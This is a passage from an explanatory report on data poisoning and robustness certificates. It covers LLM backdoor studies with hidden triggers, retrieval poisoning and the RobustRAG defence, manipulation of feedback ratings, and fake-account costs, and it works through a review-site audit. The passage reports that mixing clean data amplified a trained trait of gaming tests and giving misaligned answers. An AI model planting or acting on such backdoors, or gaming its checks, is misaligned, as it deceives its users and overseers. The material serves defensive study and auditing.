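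Those figures are for the cue that worked best. With another cue, the largest model took the harmful action on about 10% of prompts. When the researchers reduced the poison for that cue to 2,500 documents, the figure in a single run was 1.4%. That was a weak effect for ten times as many documents as in the gibberish study, so anyone stating a document budget has to specify the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

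The two trends may differ because the poisons changed different kinds of behavior. A preference between companies affects ordinary answers, which post-training also changes. Clean post-training data doesn't contain the cue, so it provides little training signal to remove a response to that cue. Neither study tested this explanation. To guarantee anything about the finished model, a developer would have to measure the effect after post-training, since its direction is hard to predict.

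### When the share still matters

For general loss of quality, the poisoned share is still informative. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed

Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where C and a depended on the size of the model and how long it had trained.

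The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by removing poison. Cutting the share of poison by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 10,000 if a = 2, but only by a factor of 10 if a = 1/2. Halder and colleagues prove that a should be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly as poison enters. The model's parameters then move by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss rises with the square of that distance near the lowest point of a smooth curve. Their fitted exponents were not whole numbers, so something in real training must break the smoothness, and they suggest that rare, extreme examples do. Ignoring such examples loses information, but learning from them gives poison more influence.

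A developer may therefore need two budgets, a share of the tokens for overall quality and a number of documents for each backdoor.

### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Even specifying a number of documents is not enough if the effect depends on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists under an instruction to answer in German, and each request mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up traits from such data if a copy of the same model wrote it. After this training, the model never answered ordinary questions in German.

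The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for requests that did not mention Michael. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when none or all of the lists were poisoned, and peaked at about 59% when 30% were.

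A simplified version of their explanation uses two numbers. Let a be the tendency towards German that the model associates with the number task, and b the tendency it associates with the name Michael. The poisoned examples contain both, so they only require a + b = 1. A method that minimizes a² + b² under this constraint gives a = b = 1/2. The clean examples contain the task without the name and show no tendency towards German, so they require a = 0. Now b must be 1, and the name alone has twice its former effect on an ordinary question. Clarke and colleagues think the model initially associates most of the tendency with the task, in which case b starts well below 1/2 and increases by more.

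The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. Some training examples showed a model gaming its tests under a prompt that asked it to do so. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt, about the same as before training. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

These experiments concern fine-tuning, and the effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. But they undermine the common shortcut of training on a suspicious batch alone and assuming that mixing it with clean data can only make it safer.

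### Ratings that train a chatbot

A developer may train a chatbot on ratings of its answers from a paid panel or from anyone with an account. Hillel and colleagues' attack needed only one ordinary user, so the budget should count people or accounts, and the developer should limit how much each can contribute.

Even on a panel with one account per person, people can distort the result by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard training from feedback in effect uses a Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose three labellers rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. Answer A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two supporters of B falsely rank A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7.

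A strategyproof method would remove the incentive to do this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k labellers, such a method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because strategyproofness limits how the method can use people's preferences, even if it knows them perfectly.

Their median method avoids this loss, provided the developer can adjust each feature of the answers independently. If the features are length and formality, any average length must be possible with any average formality. The best policy then sets each feature to one end of its range, and taking the median turns the choice into a separate majority vote on each feature. A labeller who prefers long answers can't gain by voting for short ones. This condition fails if, for example, detailed answers have to be long, because the choices of length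 and detail then affect each other.

A majority vote also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If 51 labellers slightly prefer long answers and 49 strongly prefer short ones, the median preference is for long answers, although short ones would give a higher average benefit. The method's accuracy guarantee therefore can't hold for every possible panel.

It also requires a lot of data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed shortfall is

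√(d/k) + κ·k·√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ measures how well those comparisons cover the best policy. With ten features, 100 labellers and κ = 1, the first term is about 0.32. Making the second term equally small takes a million comparisons from each person. With 1,000 labellers the first term falls to 0.1, but matching it takes a billion comparisons each. This is an upper bound, so the method may do better in practice, but it gives no useful guarantee for a panel of ordinary size.

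The theorem assumes that each labeller compares a fixed set of answers chosen by someone else and can lie only about preferences. Of the theorem's conditions, this one is the most likely to fail on a public chatbot, because users write their own prompts and so influence the answers as well as the ratings. A cap on each account's weight still limits that account's effect on a training step, but it is much harder to bound how far that step changes the chatbot's answers to other people.

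### Documents that a model looks up

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An attacker can then change an answer by adding false documents to the collection, without altering the training data. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five false documents per question.

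Here too, the budget should not be defined as a share of the whole collection. The smallest of the three collections in *PRA-RAG* (2026) has about 2.7 million texts. Five documents are less than 0.0002% of it, but if the system retrieves ten passages and all five are among them, they are half of the passages the model receives.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, therefore count malicious passages among those retrieved for one question. A defence is τ-robust for that question if

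M(r′, a) ≥ τ

for every response r′ that an attacker could cause by injecting up to k′ passages. M scores the quality of a response by comparing it with a correct answer a. A system that always gave the same wrong answer would have τ = 0, so this definition does not reward useless stability.

The defence RobustRAG separates the retrieved passages into groups, has the language model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers, which it can do by vote for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and puts each in its own group. One malicious passage would push the lowest-ranked honest one off the list, so the certificate uses only the top nine. If six of these support "Everest" and three support "K2", the lead of three is larger than the one vote an attacker can add, so the answer is safe.

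With two malicious passages, only the top eight count. If the ninth supported "Everest", the vote is now five to three, a lead of two. The lead must be larger than two, so RobustRAG cannot certify the answer.

Larger groups give the model more passages for each answer but leave fewer votes. If all ten passages are in one group, the system is an ordinary RAG system, and one malicious passage can control its only answer.

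On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It could certify a correct answer for 38% of the questions, while the ordinary system could certify none. The main tests allowed one malicious passage in ten, so these certificates would not cover an attack with five malicious passages. In tests, RobustRAG reduced the success rate of known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

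No method of combining the answers can help when malicious passages outnumber the useful honest ones. Popular questions have many honest sources, but an attacker who wants to mislead people about a small business that has only one web page may need just two false pages, even if the average certified accuracy is high.

*PRA-RAG*, a later method, draws several overlapping subsets of the retrieved passages. By default, it retrieves eight passages and puts three in each subset. Its tests include one poisoned passage among the eight, which leaves about 63% of possible subsets free of poison, but a second poisoned passage would reduce that to 36%.

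### When two texts are the same answer

A vote requires a way to tell when two answers agree. This is easy for labels such as "legitimate" and "spam", but "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest" are all correct answers to the same question. If a system compares exact wording, it counts these honest votes as three different answers, and two identical false answers can win.

RobustRAG's first method keeps the keywords that appear in enough of the answers and has the model write a final answer using only these. Suppose a keyword must appear in at least three answers and the attacker controls one passage. In the answers from the other passages, "Everest" appears seven times, "Nepal" twice and "Fuji" never. The attacker cannot remove "Everest" or add "Fuji", but can decide whether "Nepal" is kept. To compute the certificate, RobustRAG has the model answer from each of the two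 possible keyword sets and takes the lower score as τ. The number of sets doubles with each undecided keyword, and RobustRAG reports τ = 0 if there are more than 32,768 sets, the number produced by 15 undecided keywords.

Keyword matching works best for short answers. It treats "Everest" and "Sagarmatha", two names for the same mountain, as unrelated, and it may not distinguish "the drug is safe" from "the drug is not safe".

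For longer texts, RobustRAG combines the model's predictions one token at a time. For each passage, the model assigns every possible next token a probability between 0 and 1, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. One malicious passage can change a token's total by at most 1, so a token with a large enough lead is certain to be chosen. If the lead is small, the system instead uses the token that the model would have chosen without the passages. An attacker may still be able to control which of these two tokens appears, and each leads to a different continuation, so the certificate has to cover every continuation that could result.

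*PRA-RAG* combines the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and can turn the result back into text. This handles different wordings more flexibly, but a small distance between two embeddings does not guarantee that a reader would consider the texts equivalent.

τ-robustness scores whole responses, which avoids defining which texts are the same. But the score for a long answer may come from another language model acting as a judge. The certificate then proves only that the judge's score stays high, which doesn't guarantee a good response if the judge is mistaken.

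*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies certificates to text from models with poisoned training data, and distinguishes stability from validity. A stability certificate proves that the text does not change, while a validity certificate proves that the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful text. Suppose 100 models vote on the next word in "take ___ mg", with 70 votes for 200, 20 for 250 and 10 for 2,000. An attacker who controls 25 models can switch their votes from 200 to 250 and create a tie, so the answer is stable only if the attacker controls 24 or fewer. Creating a tie between 200 and 2,000 takes 30 models, so an attacker who controls 29 or fewer cannot cause that overdose.

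Validity is often closer to what people want, because a harmless change of wording doesn't violate it. But someone has to list the harmful outputs in advance, including variants such as "2,000", "two thousand" and "ten times the usual dose". The 2026 work also gives bounds for whole phrases, which helps when the harm lies in a combination of words.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, a dishonest client might send the server an arbitrary gradient, or it might follow the protocol but train on false data. The first attack is at least as powerful as the second, since the client can always calculate the gradient that false data would produce. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that the two are equally powerful in personalised systems, where every client gets its own model, provided that the system learns an accurate model for any honest client with enough data.

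*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains the idea behind the proof. The attacker decides which model would cause the desired effect, generates random inputs, and labels them as that model would. For example, to make the system learn y = −3x for the attacker's account, the attacker submits random values of x with y = −3x. An honest client might have such data, so a system that serves honest clients well has to learn this rule. The rule then influences other clients' models through the shared part of the system.

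Lower bounds proved for arbitrary gradients therefore also apply to false data in these systems. Checking that each client has calculated its gradient correctly would not stop the attack, because the attacking client correctly calculates its gradient from false data. The equivalence between arbitrary gradients and false data can fail if the system restricts what each client may submit.

### Spam filters

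A spam filter's budget has to cover both senders and the recipients who report messages. If the provider assumes that attackers control only the reports, certificates for changed labels apply, and staff can check a sample of the labels by reading the messages.

Bounds on average error apply only partly, because they assume that future messages come from the same population as the honest training examples. Legitimate mail changes slowly, so a bound on how much of it the filter blocks may remain valid for some time. But spammers rewrite their messages once the filter starts blocking them, so a bound on how much spam gets through can fail within days, even if nobody poisoned the training data.

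A provider can also let each recipient's own reports override the shared filter. False reports from other accounts then cannot block a sender the recipient has marked as legitimate, though they can still block someone writing to the recipient for the first time.

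## Checking whether a published guarantee covers a real system

Suppose a review site announces that its product scores are "provably robust to 100 fake accounts". Its technical note explains that ratings are whole numbers from −10 to 10, and that the site combines them with Allouah and colleagues' regularised median, setting L to 0.02. The proof is correct. A merchant, regulator or engineer who wants to rely on the scores still has to find out what it promises about this site, and can do so in six steps:

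1. Restate the claim with its threat model, protected quantity, baseline and order of quantifiers.
2. Convert the budget into money and effort.
3. Check whether the baseline is the comparison that users of the system care about.
4. Put the system's own numbers into the bound and see whether the result is small enough to matter.
5. Trace the data from the user to the screen, through repeated retraining, and note what the proof leaves out.
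6. Compare the proof with the results of attack tests.

The site's threat model assumes an attacker with up to 100 extra accounts, each of which rates a product once. The protected quantity is that product's score, and the baseline is the score that the other ratings would have produced. The site fixed its rule in advance, and the bound holds for every set of ratings the attacker could submit. The bound is 100 × 0.02 = 2 points, but the announcement gave only the number 100.

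One limit already visible in the restatement is that hijacking an account can move the score twice as far as adding a new one, so 100 hijacked accounts can move it by 4 points.

### What fake accounts cost

Most large platforms text a code to a new user's phone before opening an account. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers sell these verifications, so a fake account has a market price. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) to track this price across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

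In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The worldwide average was $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. These prices let us calculate what an attacker would pay to exceed some of the certificates described earlier.

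| Certificate | Fake accounts covered | Cost of one more than that at $0.12 each | At $4.93 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORE, 943 users, highest possible | 10 | $1.32 | $54 |
| PORE, 6,040 users, highest possible | 27 | $3.36 | $138 |
| Partition voting, 700 votes to 200, one part per account | 249 | $30 | $1,233 |

An attack larger than the certificate covers may still fail, but the proof doesn't rule it out. The review site's 100 accounts would cost $12 at the average price of an Amazon account.

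When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If the buyer also pays for failed attempts, a price of $0.26 per attempt becomes $1.24 per working account with the first vendor and at most $0.29 with the second.

The reviewer should use the lowest price that gets an attacker onto the site, which may be well below the average. COTSI's *Methodology* gives a typical price of around 50 cents, about four times the Amazon average, and weights its averages by the number of verifications for sale. If a site accepts phone numbers from anywhere, the high price in Japan does not protect its Japanese users, because the attacker can buy British numbers. WhatsApp and Telegram are different because other users can see a number's country. Verification prices for the two apps rose by an average of 15%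 and 12% before national elections, probably because influence campaigns needed local numbers.

An attacker may not need to open accounts, because comments can be bought directly. A 2022 study found that about €10 could buy 200 comments on a typical social media post. Cost estimates need a date because prices also change with the law. For example, vendors had suspended Russian verifications by September 2025, after Russia banned registrations by third parties.

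### Identity checks and the people they exclude

Stricter identity checks can make fake accounts much more expensive. The Cambridge researchers attribute high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. But one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so vendors spread its cost over many sales. They can't spread the cost across platforms when only one site uses the check, as with proof of purchase.

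Suppose the review site accepts ratings only from people who bought the product there. A seller promoting their own $30 charger can buy it through fake accounts and get back everything except the site's commission. With a 15% commission, each false review costs $4.50 plus $0.12 for the phone check, so 100 of them cost $462 instead of $12. Attacking a competitor's charger costs more, because the competitor keeps the money. The purchase requirement therefore protects better against sabotage than against self-promotion. It also doesn't stop real customers from accepting payment for good reviews.

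Every check excludes some honest people as well:

- A phone check excludes people without a phone, and may exclude family members who share one.
- A photo ID check excludes people without documents, and deters those who have reason to stay anonymous, such as patients reviewing a clinic.
- A purchase check excludes anyone who received the product as a gift or bought it elsewhere.

The site's guarantee does not cover this harm, because its baseline includes only people who passed the check. Suppose 300 people who bought the charger on the site would rate it 8, and 100 who bought it in shops would rate it 2. The average for all 400 is 6.5. With a purchase check, the site's average is 8, which matches the clean-data baseline, so the measured harm is zero. A reviewer can find this problem by asking how many people start to register but give up, and whether they differ from those who finish.

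### A bound that is true and too weak

Although the review site's bound is only a tenth of the width of its scale, a change of 2 points can move a product from near the bottom to near the top if nearly all products score between 5 and 8. The bound also applies to scores, while shoppers mostly care about which product comes first.

Suppose charger A has a score of 6.7 and charger B has 6.4. When a regularised median falls between two whole numbers, it equals L times the difference between the number of ratings above it and the number below. With L = 0.02, A has 335 more ratings above its score than below, and B has 320 more. Eight fake accounts, whose phone checks cost about $1 in total, each rate A −10 and B 10. A's difference falls to 327 and its score to 6.54, while B's difference rises to 328 and its score to 6.56, so B takes first place.

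The purchase check would make this attack more expensive. The cheapest method for B's seller might then be to review only B, which takes 16 accounts and raises B's score to 6.72. At $4.62 each, the accounts cost about $74, which is still very little if first place brings in hundreds of dollars a week.

A reviewer can catch most weak bounds by comparing them with three quantities. The first is the largest possible harm. The bound of 1.85 on the parity gap, derived earlier, fails this comparison because no gap can exceed 1. The second is the smallest change that would alter a decision, here 0.3 points. The third is the score of a system that ignores its users, since such a system might satisfy the same bound. If the vendor gives only the order of the bound, such as √(kα), the reviewer has to ask for the constant before making any of these comparisons.

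### What happens outside the proof

The proof covers the step that turns ratings into a score. On this invented site, a second model also chooses "top picks" from what people click on, a language model summarises the written reviews, and staff remove reviews after complaints. The 2-point bound doesn't cover an attacker who buys clicks, writes reviews meant to manipulate the summary, or files false complaints against honest reviewers.

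The reviewer can find such gaps by following one rating, one click and one complaint through the software and listing everything each can change. Each stage needs its own guarantee, or at least its own tests. A proof for the score also depends on the stages before it. For example, if staff remove 50 honest ratings because of false complaints, the score can move by a further point.

### Damage that builds up over repeated retraining

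Most guarantees treat the data from honest users as fixed. In a live system, each training run affects what those users see, and so what they click on, buy and rate before the next run.

Suppose the site ranks its top picks by total clicks. Product A has 1,000 clicks and product B has 980. First place attracts 100 honest clicks a day and second place attracts 40. An attacker adds 21 clicks to B, which puts it in front. Ten days later, staff find and delete all the false clicks. B now has 1,980 honest clicks and A has 1,400, so B stays first. Without the attack, A would have had 2,000 and B 1,380. Retraining on the clean data does not undo the damage, because honest users produced that data while looking at a manipulated page.

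A simple model shows how the errors can add up. Let δ be the largest error that the attacker can add in one run. Let g be the error in the next run that a one-point error causes by changing honest users' behaviour. If the attacker has a new budget for every run, the error after T runs is at most

δ · (1 + g + g² + … + g^(T−1)).

With δ = 0.1 and 30 daily runs, the result depends almost entirely on g.

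| Feedback (g) | Bound after 30 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 16.4 |

The guarantee for a single run remains useful if g is well below 1, but if g is 1 or above, the reviewer can infer little from it about the system after a month. A site can estimate g by showing a random group of users a slightly altered ranking and measuring how their clicks and ratings change. If the site has never run such an experiment, the reviewer has no basis for extending a single-run guarantee to a year of operation.

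For the review site's scores, the budget of 100 must cover every fake account that has ever rated a product, because each recalculation uses all the ratings to date. The site must also assume that the score people see before rating a product doesn't affect the rating they give.

Even without feedback, guarantees that involve chance weaken when a system runs repeatedly. Each time PORE runs, the probability that its certificates are wrong for any user is at most 0.1%. Over 365 daily runs, the bound on the probability of at least one error rises to about 37%. Differential privacy guarantees also weaken with each new release that uses the same account's data.

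### Reading attack tests beside proofs

Suppose a certificate guarantees that up to 40 fake accounts can't change a system's output, and testers have changed it with 300. The smallest number that can change the output is then between 41, the lower limit set by the certificate, and 300, the upper limit set by the successful attack. A failed attack doesn't narrow this range, because a better attack might succeed with the same number of accounts.

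The two limits sometimes meet, as in the exact certificates for very small models. In the charger example, each account can narrow the gap between the scores by at most 0.04, so eight is the smallest number of accounts that can reverse the order.

An attack can also do more harm than a proof seems to allow. If the proof is correct, the system must violate one of the proof's assumptions. Attack tests are therefore useful even for a system with a proof, especially when the attacker has a goal that the designers did not consider.

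Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested attackers who want to avoid detection. Regression models predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. The attacker chooses false records to maximise

α · damage − (1 − α) · risk of detection,

after scaling the two quantities so that neither dominates. Damage is the model's squared error on clean data. The risk is lowest for records about one standard deviation above or below what a clean model would predict, where many honest records also lie. When α is 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and when it is 0.1 mostly about staying hidden. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

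The researchers tested defences on data about loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. One defence, TRIM, repeatedly retrains the model on the records it fits best. Another, SEVER, removes records with unusual gradients. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences left the model less accurate than it was with no defence. Even against attackers who made no effort to hide, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned.

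A defence can do harm. Suppose 90 honest records have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and ten false records all have an error of exactly 1. A filter deletes the ten records with the largest errors. About ten honest records have errors larger than 1.6 in either direction, so the filter deletes those and keeps all the false ones. This raises the poisoned share from 10% to 11% and removes the most unusual honest records.

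SEVER and some similar methods have proofs, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that the proofs' assumptions usually fail in practice when attackers try to avoid detection. Most of the defences also depend on knowing what share of the data is false, and an operator rarely knows this. The stealthy attacks did less harm to an undefended model than the obvious attacks did, so the results do not mean that stealthy attacks are the most damaging, and the comparison is often between two moderately damaged models.

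The researchers also propose a defence, BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are and discards records that fall too far outside the predicted range. It does not require knowing what share of the data is poisoned, and it did better than most of the other defences when that share exceeded 20% to 30%. But the evidence for it is experimental, and the attacks tested were not designed to defeat it. A reviewer should therefore give it the same weight as the data filters that Koh and colleagues later broke.

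A poisoned share of 30% can be realistic because the training data for these models often comes from networks of sensors. Many of the sensors have the same maker and the same flaw, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise the rest with little extra effort. A poisoning budget based on a fixed amount of effort per device would therefore be far too small.

### What the rules require

A testable threshold must state how much an attacker can change, which quantity is measured, and how far that quantity may move, such as "adding 100 accounts changes no score by more than 0.5 points". Neither the EU's AI Act nor NIST's taxonomy contains such a threshold for data poisoning.

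Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs affect its future inputs, which is the feedback problem described above. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article does not require them to state how large an attack the system can withstand.

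These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. One reason for the changes was that the technical standards were late. Product scores on a review site are not among the listed uses, but a freelancing site that uses AI to select applicants would probably be covered.

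The standard meant to support Article 15's cybersecurity rules, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (May 2026), is still a draft. It has sections on testing resistance to poisoning and on acceptance criteria, so it could eventually provide a testable threshold. Its introduction states that the measures do not guarantee protection against all attacks, and it lets providers use alternatives if they can justify them. The public enquiry in Germany ran until 15 July, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body, and publication is planned for January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and holds comments over for the next version. A reviewer should therefore check which version a vendor has used.

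DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* listing gives a date of January 2027 for prEN 18229-2, a separate draft on accuracy and robustness. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the AI Act. The first standard cited for the Act covers quality management under Article 17 (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026), so following it creates no presumption about robustness.

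Vendors can cite ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard with 13 principles for securing AI systems from design to end of life. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) lists data poisoning among the risks the standard addresses. Following the standard is evidence of good security practice, but a reviewer would still need a bound or a test result to know how much an attacker could change.

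NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary guidance that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes defences and their limits. It is useful for restating a vague claim more precisely, but it does not set a standard that a vendor can pass or fail.

### The corrected claim

The review site's proof survives all six steps, but the announcement does not. Suppose testers also tried 100 fake accounts on several products and moved no score by more than 0.5 points. For those products, the worst possible change is somewhere between the largest one the testers achieved and 2 points, so the site cannot advertise 0.5 as a guarantee. An accurate version of its claim would be:

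> If no more than 100 fake accounts ever rate a product, and each rates it once, they can move its score by at most 2 points from what the other ratings would give. This assumes that seeing a manipulated score does not change how other people rate. Fewer than 100 fake accounts can change the order of products with similar scores. On 1 December 2026, eight accounts, costing about $1 in total for phone checks, could have changed which charger came first. The guarantee does not cover hijacked accounts, removed reviews, top picks or review summaries, and does not show that the scores are accurate.
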